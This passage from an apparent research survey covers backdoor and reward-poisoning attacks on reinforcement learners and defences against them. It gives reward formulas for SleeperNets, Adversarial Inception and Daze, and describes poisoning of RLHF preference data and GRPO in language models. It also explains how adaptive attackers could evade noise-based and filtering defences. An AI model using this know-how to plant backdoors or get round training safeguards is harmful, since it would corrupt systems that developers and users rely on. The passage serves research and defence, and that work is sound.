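The first two conditions apply at every stage, in every state that the target policy visits. The attacker can succeed with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes if and only if ε* > 0. Finding ε* is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

Features can protect a learner because they link the rewards of different states and actions. Suppose each episode lasts one step and starts in one of two states. The target action has features (1, 0) and earns 0.2 in the first state, and has features (0, 1) and earns 0.8 in the second. The second condition then fixes the weights at 0.2 and 0.8. If another action in the first state has features (0.5, 0.5), its reward must be 0.5 in any false task the attacker can construct, which is 0.3 more than the target action earns there. The margin ε* is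 therefore at most −0.3, and the attack fails. In a table, each state and action has a separate entry, so the attacker could cut the other action's reward to zero.

An attacker who can keep altering rewards throughout training may still succeed on a task that the test classifies as robust, but the amount of tampering required grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measured this test's accuracy using features that a neural network had learned, because their three control tasks are not linear. The target policies included one that makes the HalfCheetah robot run backwards. The network learned different features in each training run, and the same task was vulnerable with some features and robust with others. So to judge whether a target is vulnerable, an attacker needs to know or estimate how the learner represents the task, but does not need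 to follow the learner's updates.

Their attack for an unknown environment estimates what it needs during training. Against learners that build a model of the task and assume the best about whatever is uncertain, the total alteration required grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes, so 16 times as much training requires about 8 times as much alteration.

### Backdoors built into the false task

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by designing a false task in which the best policy does well on the normal task and takes a chosen action whenever the trigger appears. Early attacks such as TrojDRL gave a fixed reward for the chosen action in triggered states and a fixed penalty for any other. These attacks fail when another action leads to enough future reward to make up for the penalty. The extra rewards can also lead the learner away from its normal task.

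Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, remove the future from the calculation. Their attacker waits until an episode ends, picks a small random share of its steps and adds the trigger to the recorded observations. It then replaces the reward at each of those steps with

1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′),

where the first term is 1 if the learner took the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. Suppose the next state is worth 40 and γ is 0.99. The target action gets a reward of −38.6 and any other action gets −39.6. Future rewards add back 39.6, so the learner values the target action at 1 and the others at 0, whatever happens next. The attacker also corrects the reward of the preceding step, so that the trigger does not distort the value of normal states.

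Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal in the triggered states of this false task if and only if it always takes the target action there. They also prove that a policy is optimal in the false task's normal states if and only if it is optimal in the same states of the real task. Both guarantees concern optimal policies, so they apply to a deep learner only to the extent that it finds one.

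The attacker estimates V by adding up the rewards that followed in the recorded episode, so the attacker does not need the learner's parameters or algorithm. The attacker does need the learner's discount factor and must have broken into the machine on which the learner trains.

Against PPO, SleeperNets averaged a 100 per cent success rate in all six environments tested, including driving, robot navigation and stock trading. The victims kept at least 96.5 per cent of their normal reward. On Highway Merge, a driving task, TrojDRL succeeded 57.2 per cent of the time when it could alter only observations and rewards.

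The attackers in these experiments also stopped poisoning whenever the trigger already worked every time, which cut the share of poisoned steps on Breakout to 0.001 per cent. To do this, an attacker must be able to check how the current policy responds to the trigger. An attacker who can check this does not need to predict when the backdoor will work.

### Keeping the false rewards plausible

A reward of −38.6 stands out in a game where rewards lie between 0 and 1. On the Atari game Q*bert, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards between −5 and +6. A simple range check would catch these rewards, and reward clipping would remove most of their effect.

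Rathbun and colleagues designed Adversarial Inception to work within the normal range of rewards. Attacking within that range is difficult in, for example, a task with two actions, where one earns a reward of 1 on every later step and the other ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the first action is worth 99. If the second is the target action, the attacker can give it a reward of at most 1, so the learner will ignore the trigger.

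So at a step where the learner took the good action, the attacker adds the trigger and records the target action instead. The target action then appears to lead to the same future as the good action, plus a reward of 1, for a total of 100.

The guarantee is similar to the one for SleeperNets, with the added condition that every reward stays within the normal range. It applies to an idealised version of the attack, in which taking the target action in a triggered state always leads where the best action would have led. A real attacker cannot change what happened. It also does not know which action was best, so it estimates the best action with its own Q-network. Like SleeperNets, the attack uses the learner's discount factor but not its parameters.

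The table compares the two attacks against PPO learners when both had to keep rewards within the range they had observed.

| Task | Steps poisoned | Adversarial Inception | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Network defence | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% |

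On Highway Merge, SleeperNets had succeeded every time without the limit. When the researchers left the change of action out of their own attack, its success rate on the network defence task stayed below 5 per cent. Their attack therefore depends mainly on making the target action appear to have good consequences.

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, object that outsiders would rarely have this much access to a training machine. They put the attack in the component that stores recorded experience, software that developers often download and seldom inspect. Every model trained with the component then acquires the backdoor, even if the model's owner changes the network's architecture and retrains it from scratch.

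### Fitting the trigger to the learner

In the attacks so far, the attacker picks the trigger by hand. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses it systematically. The attacker first waits until a statistical test on recent scores shows that the learner's performance has levelled off. On Hopper, the learner's normal performance stayed near zero when the trigger was introduced from the start of training. The attacker then measures which part of the observation most influences the learner's actions, and uses the gradient of the policy to find the value for that part that most favours the target action. During the rest of training, the attacker inserts this trigger, sometimes forces the target action, and gives a high reward whenever the learner takes it.

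Under the threat model, the attacker knows the environment but not the learner's parameters or network structure. However, computing a gradient requires a copy of the policy, so the method as described is closer to a white-box attack. It uses the learner's current policy without simulating future updates. An attacker without access to that policy might be able to train a substitute in the environment.

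Across nine control tasks, TooBadRL succeeded 87 to 100 per cent of the time against PPO, but only 54 to 74 per cent against A2C. Some older attacks did better on individual tasks. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 99.9 per cent for PPO on Acrobot, but its results table gives 94.8 per cent.

### Backdoors without access to rewards

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the attacker's access to the rewards. Their attacker writes the simulator that someone else uses to train a learner. Many robotics simulators only take in actions and return states, and the user computes the rewards separately, so the attacker can neither see nor change them.

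The Daze attack relies on random actions being a bad strategy in almost any task. The simulator occasionally shows the learner a state with the trigger. If the learner takes the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger, and the episode continues normally. If the learner takes any other action, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. Ignoring the trigger therefore lowers the learner's reward under its own reward function.

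The researchers prove that any optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears, and is also optimal in the original task. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. The only thing the attacker needs to know about the learner is which actions it can send to the simulator.

| Learner and game | Steps with the trigger | Success rate | Normal reward, attacked | Normal reward, clean |
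|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Q*bert | 0.3% | 96.5% | 13,529 | 13,574 |
| DQN, Q*bert | 1% | 95.0% | 12,805 | 13,574 |
| DQN, Breakout | 0.3% | 74.1% | 334 | 349 |
| DQN, Breakout | 1% | 90.1% | 321 | 349 |

With the trigger on 1 per cent of steps, Daze succeeded against DQN more than 90 per cent of the time in both games, but 0.3 per cent was not enough in Breakout. At 0.3 per cent, with batches of 32 drawn uniformly from the buffer, only about one batch in 11 contains a transition that starts in a triggered state. The attacker cannot tell which batches these are and does not need to know.

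Against PPO, Daze succeeded between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time in four Atari games at the 0.3 per cent rate. This rate leaves out the steps on which the simulator acts at random, so it understates the interference. Those steps made up at most another 0.23 per cent of the total in the PPO experiments on Atari, and up to 2.3 per cent in a robot driving task. The researchers also transferred poisoned policies from simulation to two physical robots, and the trigger made one drive into another robot.

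Daze did better against TD3 than against PPO on three simulated robots, with success rates of at least 99.5 per cent. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 learns the penalty more easily because it builds its targets from the estimated value of the next state. But DQN builds its targets the same way and was harder to attack in both Atari games, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### Poisoned rewards in language models

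Developers often train language models using a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO then trains the language model to score well. An attacker who corrupts the comparisons changes the task before the reinforcement learning begins.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that needs no forecast of the PPO updates. The poisoned comparisons teach the reward model to prefer compliance with harmful requests when a trigger is present, and the attacker reuses the same data set during PPO training. Once the reward model has this false preference, an efficient learner will move towards it by itself.

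The same work points out that this attack does not work against another training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates several answers to each question, scores them with a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer is correct, and favours those that score above the group's average. It uses no preference data that an attacker could corrupt.

The attacker can still supply some of the answers. Blagoev and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison GRPO this way when several computers share the answers they generate. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a group has eight answers, two of them from an attacker who adds a fixed phrase to each. Both of the attacker's answers and three of the six honest ones are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.625. The attacker's answers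 score 0.375 above it, while the honest answers are on average 0.125 below it, so the update makes the phrase more likely. If all eight answers were correct, every reward would equal the average and the update would not reinforce the phrase. The attack requires no forecast because the attacker needs to know how to answer the question correctly, but not the model's current parameters.

### Comparison with forecasting attacks

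| Attack | What the attacker must know about the learner | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|
| Action evasion, action inducing | Its possible actions | Rewards, as they arrive |
| SleeperNets | Its discount factor | Observations and rewards, after each episode |
| Adversarial Inception | Its discount factor | Observations, actions and rewards, after each episode |
| TooBadRL | Its current policy, including gradients | Observations, actions and rewards, as they occur |
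| Daze | Its possible actions | The simulator's states and responses |
| VA2C-P (forecasting) | Its algorithm, plus its parameters if white-box | A batch of records, before the update |

Most of these attackers know less about the learner than a VA2C-P attacker does, but they often have more control over its training. The SleeperNets attacker has broken into the training machine, and the Daze attacker decides what happens after every action. The attacker in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* has neither power and cannot create a false task, so it has to carry out whole training runs in advance to find harmful messages. Forecasting seems to help most when an attacker cannot change what the learner is rewarded for.

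Fixed attacks take little computation. Daze needs little more than a few extra lines of code in a simulator and, unlike *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, no practice victims. But fixed attacks can be slow to take effect if the learner has to reach states it rarely visits. An adaptive attacker can lead the learner there, as Zhang and colleagues showed on their chain. Action evasion mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't need the learner to adopt a particular policy. Backdoor attackers avoid it by adding the trigger to states the learner is already visiting.

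Neither forecasting attacks nor fixed attacks are consistently easier to hide. Action evasion and SleeperNets can produce rewards far outside the normal range, and a learner under action evasion performs visibly badly. Adversarial Inception keeps both rewards and normal performance close to what the victim expects. The random steps in Daze resemble the random variation that robotics developers add to simulators. A forecast could in principle help an attacker find the smallest alteration that works, but no study has tested whether a forecasting attack would be harder to detect than a fixed one with the same effect.

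## Defences that make updates harder to predict

The designer of a learner can try to make its updates harder to forecast by adding randomness. This defence assumes that the attacker relies on a replica of the learner or some other forecast, that randomness makes the learner diverge from that forecast, and that the attack does less damage as a result.

Some attackers rely on a replica of the learner, including those in the policy induction attack and the black-box version of VA2C-P. A white-box attacker can reread the learner's parameters after every update, so a forecast that drifts does little harm to the attack. Action evasion doesn't require the attacker to forecast individual updates.

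Randomness makes networks' parameters diverge, but in Behzadan and Munir's Pong experiment, most altered frames also affected a second network with different weights. A useful defence therefore has to also make the networks respond differently.

A less accurate forecast may weaken an attack only slightly. In Behzadan and Hsu's imitation experiments, replicas trained on only 1,000 observations were poor at producing alterations but still good at choosing which frames to alter.

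### Noise in the parameters

The best-studied defence of this kind is parameter-space noise, which changes the network's weights at random during training. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, introduced a version called NoisyNet to help learners explore, with no security purpose in mind. In NoisyNet, each noisy weight is

w = μ + σξ,

where μ is a mean, σ is a scale and ξ is random noise that averages zero. The learner adjusts μ and σ by gradient descent and draws a new ξ after every training step. A weight with a mean of 0.5 and a scale of 0.1 would be 0.58 if ξ came out at 0.8, and 0.43 if the next draw were −0.7. The learner no longer uses the ε-greedy rule. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and its actions vary because the weights do.

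The noise is large at first. In a layer with 512 inputs, the initial settings for a DQN give the means a standard deviation of about 0.026 and the noise a standard deviation of about 0.018. However, only the fully connected layers, which turn image features into Q-values, are noisy, and not the convolutional layers that extract those features from the pixels.

NoisyNet also removes some of the predictability that a target network provides. In a noisy DQN, the target network has its own noise, so the target for a stored transition,

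y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′; ξ′),

changes with each draw of ξ′. The target network's means and scales stay fixed between copies, though, so the average target does too. An attacker who wants to know the exact next update is worse off, while one who needs only the average update loses much less.

Under the ε-greedy rule, a DQN's actions become more predictable as ε falls. NoisyNet does not always follow this pattern. Fortunato and colleagues tracked the average size of its noise scales σ in five Atari games. The average fell in the last layer in every game, but in the layer before that it fell in two and rose in three. Gradient descent sets the scales to reduce the learner's loss, so a designer cannot count on any particular amount of noise to obstruct an attacker.

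### Tests against the policy induction attack

In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir tested whether NoisyNet protects a DQN. They trained two ordinary DQNs with ε-greedy exploration and two with NoisyNet on each of three Atari games: Enduro, Assault and one printed as "Blackout", presumably Breakout. The attacker followed the policy induction method, using FGSM to change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The attack began when the learner was close to its best performance.

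The ordinary DQN's score fell in all three games. The noisy DQN's score fell much less, and in Assault the attack had almost no effect. Behzadan and Munir give these results only as curves, so the benefit is hard to quantify, and with so few models per game, some of it could be chance. The attacker also did not try to adapt to the noise.

The researchers suggest that the noise helps because altered frames transfer less well to a noisy network and because a noisy network generalises better. Only the first reason has to do with prediction. If the noise simply makes a network less sensitive to small changes in an image, it would help even against an attacker who knew every random draw.

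Their tests on finished policies somewhat favour the second explanation. The noisy policies lost less than the ordinary ones even when the attacker could read the parameters and so did not need a replica. This evidence is weaker if the attacker computed an alteration using one draw of the noise and the learner acted using another, because the attack would still have had to transfer between the two draws.

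The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the technique as "very effective" against training-time and test-time attacks, in both black-box and white-box settings. This claim is too broad, because the training-time experiment included only a black-box attacker.

### The opposite result a year earlier

Behzadan and Munir had already compared ε-greedy and NoisyNet exploration in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, where the attacker could read the weights during training. When the attacker altered 20 or 40 per cent of observations, the ε-greedy learners' scores fell less, but the NoisyNet learners began to recover after fewer steps.

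| | 2017 comparison | 2018 mitigation study |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Breakout, Pong | Enduro, Assault, "Blackout" |
| Attacker during training | Reads the weights | Uses a replica |
| Aim of each alteration | Any wrong action | The action the attacker's policy would take |
| Limit on each pixel | 0.004 | 1/255, or about 0.0039 |
| Smaller fall during training | ε-greedy | NoisyNet |
| Better finished policy under white-box attack | ε-greedy | NoisyNet |

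The attacker's access could explain part of the difference during training. An attacker who can read the current weights does not depend on a replica, so noise disrupts the attack less. But access alone cannot explain the opposite results in the last row of the table, where both studies use white-box attackers with almost the same limit on changes to each pixel.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that the ε-greedy learners in the 2017 comparison did better at test time because they took longer to start recovering and so learned from a wider variety of altered states. This explanation could apply to policies trained under attack, but not to policies trained without one, as the 2018 policies in the test-time comparison seem to have been. The games and the length of training may also matter, and DQN runs vary widely by chance. The two studies suggest that NoisyNet can help against an attacker with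 a replica, but they do not establish that unpredictability is the reason.

### Changing how much the learner explores

In their original paper on policy induction, Behzadan and Munir proposed a different defence but did not test it. Their attack relies on the learner taking fewer random actions as training goes on, so the defence would raise the exploration rate again when performance drops.

The likely benefit is modest. In the earlier Pong example, where 70 per cent of alterations work, raising the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce how often the learner takes the attacker's action from about 66 to 52 per cent. But the learner would also play worse when not under attack. Its lower score could then keep the exploration rate high, so a short attack might be enough to start the cycle.

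An experiment with falsified rewards also suggests caution. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) trained table-based learners to reach goals on 50 grids of 20 by 20 squares. The learners used SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose targets use the value of the action the learner actually takes next. The attacker knew nothing about the learner and reversed the sign of the reward with a fixed probability each time the learner reached a goal.

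When the attacks began after 1,000 episodes and reversed 30 per cent of these rewards, ε-greedy learners with low exploration rates partly recovered. Learners that explored more did worse because they reached the goal less often and so collected fewer true rewards to offset the false ones. Every learner failed when more than 40 per cent were reversed. The average reward at a goal stays positive until half the rewards are false, but a run of false ones can have a lasting effect because the learner starts to avoid the goal once its estimate turns negative. At the step size in this experiment, three reversals in a row take the estimate for a goal worth 1 from 0.4 to about −0.06.

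The most resistant learners began with entirely random actions and steadily reduced exploration to zero over 5,000 episodes. They performed almost normally when the attacker reversed fewer than 30 per cent of rewards, even if the attack began in the first episode. This result does not support the 2017 proposal, because their exploration rate followed a fixed schedule rather than rising when performance dropped. Predictability also cannot explain the differences between learners, because the attacker made no forecasts.

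Adversarially guided exploration, which Behzadan and Hsu proposed in 2019, changes which actions the learner explores. It gives each action a in state s the weight

ζ(s, a) = exp[(max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)) / ε] / Σ exp[(max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, b)) / ε],

where the sum runs over all actions b, and ε starts high and falls during training. The printed version puts the brackets in the wrong place and divides only Q(s, a) by ε. The weight is greatest for the action with the lowest Q-value, since an attacker would gain most by inducing that one. If three actions have values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, their weights are about 20, 25 and 55 per cent at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, the worst action has more than 99.9 per cent of the weight.

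This makes the learner's exploratory actions easier to predict for anyone who knows its Q-values. With three actions, an exploratory step in ordinary ε-greedy would choose each with equal probability. Any protection must therefore come from what the learner finds out about its worst actions and how to recover from them.

Behzadan and Hsu tested the method on CartPole by training a second DQN to attack the finished policy. This attacker did less damage, and used more alterations, than one trained against an ε-greedy policy. It had also not settled on a strategy after 100,000 steps, while the other had after about 90,000. That difference is small and seems to come from a single comparison. They did not test an attack during the victim's training. They also set out to compare the method with parameter-space noise, but reported results only for ε-greedy exploration.

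### Random synchronization, secret seeds and ensembles

A designer could also copy the main network to the target network at random intervals, so that an attacker could not learn the schedule. No published experiment appears to test this as a defence. *An adaptive synchronization approach for weights of deep reinforcement learning* (2020) adjusts the interval to the agent's behaviour, but does so to make learning stable, and warns that copying too often risks instability.

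Random synchronization intervals would probably do little against the policy induction attack, because with the Atari settings nearly all updates that use an altered transition happen after the next synchronization anyway.

Updating the target network by gradual averaging removes the need to hide an update schedule, but the evidence on its security is indirect. The standard versions of SAC and TD3 both use gradual averaging, and neither withstood Xu and colleagues' action evasion attack on the Hopper robot. *Auto.gov* (2023), which applies a DQN to the governance of decentralized finance, adds a target network partway through training and presents it as a way to make the learner more resilient to attacks. The network's stated purpose is to keep the targets stable, which would also make them easier to forecast, so any protection it provides does not come from making updates unpredictable.

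Keeping the random seeds secret stops an attacker from running an exact copy of the learner, without harming learning. In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir also recommend keeping the reward function, the algorithm and its settings secret, because knowing them makes attacks more precise. But a secret seed does not prevent attacks from transferring between learners, as Huang and colleagues showed with black-box attacks on finished policies.

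An ensemble can also add randomness. *MTDeep* (2017) proposes selecting one of several image classifiers at random for each input, so that an attacker does not know which one to fool, and notes that this may reduce accuracy on unaltered images. No one seems to have tested this kind of random selection among Q-networks against poisoning during training. The closest work on reinforcement learning concerns finished policies. *Network Randomization* (2019) reports that agents trained on randomly perturbed inputs were more robust to FGSM.

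### Averaging over the noise

An attacker who knows that a learner is random does not have to guess the next draw. The attacker can look for an alteration that works on average, which is how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defeated two randomized defences of image classifiers. Their method, expectation over transformation, relies on the identity

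∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is the random change that the defence makes to the input x, and f is the classifier. The attacker draws several values of t, computes a gradient for each, and follows the average.

One of the defences switched off neurons at random. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step, based on one draw of the randomness. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. The other defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack had left the classifier 32.8 per cent accurate, and they considered an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible". Averaging again reduced the accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times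 out of ten.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that an enormous number of possible random choices may not make a defence much harder to attack, because an alteration that works on a moderate sample of them often works on the rest. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes averaging over random draws to attack networks that draw their weights from a distribution, as NoisyNet does. A white-box attacker on NoisyNet could average over draws of the noise ξ, or try setting ξ to zero and using the mean weights.

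A black-box attacker would have a harder job. Athalye and colleagues knew the classifiers' weights and the noise distribution, and neither changed during the attack. An attacker on a learner in training would need a noisy replica whose means and scales kept up with the learner's. Averaging removes the uncertainty from random draws, but not the replica's errors. No one has reported a training-time attack on NoisyNet that uses averaging, so it is not known how much of the protection in the 2018 study would remain against one.

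Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether the randomness in such defences contributes to their robustness. They fixed the seed in three randomized defences of image classifiers, so that each defence used the same noise every time. Two were about as robust as before. The third, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, kept 67 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 88 per cent for the random version. Alternating between two noise patterns raised this to 83 per cent. Most of the robustness therefore came from how the defences processed the noisy images rather than from the attacker's inability to predict the noise.

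The same test would work for NoisyNet. If a DQN with NoisyNet resisted attackers equally well whether or not they knew every noise sample, its protection could not come from unpredictability.

Lucas and colleagues also show that randomness can help a persistent attacker. If a classifier adds fresh noise on each attempt and labels an altered image correctly 90 per cent of the time, it has only a 35 per cent chance of being right ten times in a row. With fixed noise, repeating the same image gains the attacker nothing. They accept that randomness helps defend against black-box attackers who refine an input through repeated queries. Repeated attempts matter less in training, where one success rarely changes a policy, though they could help an attacker who only needs the learner to try a particular action once.

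An attacker who needs to know only where training will end does not have to average out the noise. Under action evasion or a similar attack, a noisy learner is still trained towards the policy that the false rewards favour, and it may find that policy sooner if the noise helps it explore.

### What delay is worth and what it costs

Defenders can reply that randomness is useful even if a determined attacker can overcome it. In network security, a moving target defence keeps changing a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2019) describes its purpose as increasing attackers' uncertainty and the resources they need. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) provides some evidence from power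 grids, where attackers try to insert false measurements undetected. When attackers had many past measurements to learn from, choosing at random among workable configurations kept the detection rate higher than the alternatives.

Athalye and colleagues reject this reasoning for image classifiers. They argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the classifier more robust. That is fair when the attacker can work on a fixed classifier for as long as necessary, but someone attacking a learner during training often has a deadline. In the Pong experiment, a new frame arrived every 125 milliseconds. If computing one gradient took 20 milliseconds, computing ten in sequence to average them would take 200, and the attacker would miss the frame. More hardware would solve this problem, but Xu and colleagues note that some earlier attacks on reinforcement learning already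 needed at least as much computation as the learner.

Slowing an attack can also make it easier to detect. In Majadas and colleagues' experiments, the learners with steadily decreasing exploration kept reaching the goal under attack, so the attacker had to falsify many more rewards to ruin the policy, and each false reward gives the learner's owner another chance to notice.

How much randomness slows learning depends on where it comes from. NoisyNet does not seem to slow learning in Atari games. Fortunato and colleagues found that it raised DQN's median score across 57 games from 83 to 123, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. Randomness from exploration slows learning more. Without any attack, Majadas and colleagues' learners with a low fixed exploration rate reached the goal within 1,000 episodes, while those that reduced their exploration gradually did not reach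 their best performance until the end of the 5,000 episodes.

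## Defences that hold even if the attacker predicts the update

Other defences allow for an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, and in some cases everything the learner has done so far. They detect false data, limit how far it can move the policy, or stop the attacker from supplying it. Table-based Q-learning already has some protection of this kind, since an attacker limited to small reward changes cannot reverse a large gap between action values. How well the other defences work depends largely on whether an attacker who knows about them can get round them.

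### Comparing results with expectations

A reinforcement learner changes its own training data as it explores and improves, so a shift in the data is a poor sign of an attack. An alarm set loosely enough not to go off when a Pong learner improves from winning 10 per cent of points to 80 per cent would also miss many attacks. Behzadan and Munir add that many learners still choose some actions at random after training, so an odd action is not clear evidence of an attack either.

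A detector can instead compare what happened with what the learner expected. In visual foresight, a method that Behzadan and Munir review, a network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The detector raises an alarm if the policy would act very differently on the predicted frame than on the observed one. It caught 60 to 100 per cent of adversarial examples against DQNs on five Atari games, but it was designed for test-time attacks. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018) say in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* that a series of plausible false frames can reportedly fool it.

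Havens and colleagues compare rewards instead of frames, and apply the idea during training. Their meta-learned advantage hierarchy has one policy for normal conditions, one for attacks, and a "master" learner that chooses between them. The master bases its choice on the difference

ζ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

added up over several steps, where V is the estimated value of a state. Suppose the learner values the current state at 10, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state worth 4. With γ = 0.9, the difference is 1 + 3.6 − 10 = −5.4. A run of such disappointments suggests that the observations are false, so the master switches to the policy for attacks. The normal policy then stops training on altered observations.

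In the first test of the two policies, the master was told when attacks were happening. Attacks and pauses each lasted about 200 steps on average in one setting, where ordinary PPO reached 47 per cent of its normal return on unaltered observations and the pair of policies reached 99 per cent. In a separate test on a simulated pendulum, the master had to detect the attacks itself, and after some initial learning it chose the right policy with few exceptions. A follow-up in a grid world, *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (2019), found that the master's choices were sometimes unstable when attacks were long. With shorter attacks the choices were steadier, but the learner earned less reward.

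The method can react only after a bad result, and it offers no protection against reward poisoning because it assumes that the rewards are true. Havens and colleagues tested it only against random perturbations on a schedule, not against an attacker who adapted to it. They argue that evading it would be hard, because the attacker would have to keep showing the learner states that the learner expected to turn out as badly as the actual results. An attacker who can forecast the learner's values might manage this. In the example, a false observation that the learner valued at 4.6 instead of 10 would make the difference zero.

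### Filtering rewards in a wireless controller

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* uses a simpler check to protect the rewards themselves. The learner, which uses SAC, controls a radio transmitter and a panel that redirects its signals, and its reward is mainly the data rate. The defence works as follows:

1. The learner collects its first 10 rewards, which the researchers assume are genuine, and computes their mean and standard deviation.
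2. It clips each later reward to the range from −2 to 2.
3. If the clipped reward is within χ standard deviations of the mean, the learner stores the transition and updates both statistics.
4. Otherwise, it discards the transition.

Over ten runs, the filter kept the average data rate higher and more stable under an attack that reversed the sign of good rewards. It needs almost no computation, which matters for a small wireless device.

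An attacker who knew about the filter could probably get round it. Suppose the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.3 and χ is 2, so the filter accepts rewards between 0.4 and 1.6. It rejects a reward of 1.0 that the attacker has changed to −1.0, but accepts one halved to 0.5. Accepting that reward also lowers the mean, so the filter will accept slightly lower rewards next time. The researchers show results for the filter only against sign reversal, although shrinking the rewards harmed the learner more in one of their comparisons. They did not test an attacker who adapted to the filter.

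The filter can also reject genuine rewards as false when a learner improves, because the learner's first ten rewards may be much lower than those it earns later. The researchers report that setting χ to 1 removed false rewards without harming normal learning. But if rewards are normally distributed, those within one standard deviation of the mean have a standard deviation only 54 per cent of the original. A filter that kept recalculating its range from recently accepted rewards could therefore keep narrowing that range.

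### Limiting the pull of corrupted episodes

A learner does not have to identify every false record if it can limit their combined effect. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents one such method, filtered policy gradient. The attacker in the paper knows the task and the algorithm, sees the full history, and can replace any reward and next state after seeing the learner's action. Its only restriction is that it can interfere in at most a fraction ε of the episodes.

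No algorithm can fully withstand such an attacker. Zhang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a task on which, with probability at least one in four, the learned policy's return is at least ε/(2(1 − γ)) below the best policy's. With ε at 1 per cent and γ = 0.99, that gap is 0.5, compared with a highest possible return of 100. They prove this by constructing two tasks that the attacker can make look alike, although no policy does well on both.

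Their method modifies the natural policy gradient. In its ordinary form, the learner runs a batch of episodes and fits a linear model that predicts the observed returns from features of the states and actions. It then adds the model's weights w, multiplied by a step size, to the policy's parameters. False data can affect the update only through w, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the ordinary fitting procedure with a robust one called SEVER:

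1. The learner fits the model to all the episodes in the batch.
2. For each episode, it computes how strongly and in which direction that episode pulls on the weights, and subtracts the average pull.
3. It finds the direction in which these pulls vary most.
4. It scores each episode by the square of its pull in that direction.
5. If the average score is below a threshold, the learner accepts the weights and updates the policy.
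6. Otherwise, it draws a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, removes every episode that does not score below it, and fits the model again.

Suppose 99 honest episodes score about 1 each, one corrupted episode scores 4,000 and the threshold is 2. The average is about 41, so the learner applies a cut-off. This always removes the corrupted episode, because it has the highest score, while each honest episode has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of removal. The average then falls to about 1 and the learner accepts the new fit. To pass the filter, corrupted episodes must affect the weights in much the same way as honest ones, which limits the harm they can do.

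With the filter, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to ε^(1/4), however large the false rewards are, so halving the bound requires a 16-fold reduction in ε. If false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the ordinary natural policy gradient has a better bound, proportional to ε^(1/2), without any filter. Clipping rewards after any tampering can therefore give this kind of learner some protection by itself.

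These bounds describe how the damage scales but are too loose to predict its size. The bound for the filtered method also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying this by ε^(1/4) for ε = 1 per cent gives about 3,160, far above the highest possible return of 100. The proof assumes that action values are linear in known features, that there are few actions, and that training episodes start from a wide enough range of states. Without the last assumption, the guarantee weakens to d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features.

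Zhang and colleagues tested the filter with TRPO on six simulated robot tasks that do not meet these assumptions. The attacker corrupted 1 per cent of the episodes by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. Ordinary TRPO failed completely in all six tasks, while the filtered version did about as well as TRPO without an attack. In a separate test with a multiplier of 100, the HalfCheetah robot learned to run backwards with ordinary TRPO but still learned to run forwards with the filtered version.

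The attacker chose the most damaging multiplier for each learner separately but could adjust nothing else, so this was a limited test against an adaptive attacker. A more capable attacker might design false episodes to pass the filter, or use the whole budget on a few batches and leave no honest episodes in them for comparison. The theory covers such attackers only if its assumptions hold.

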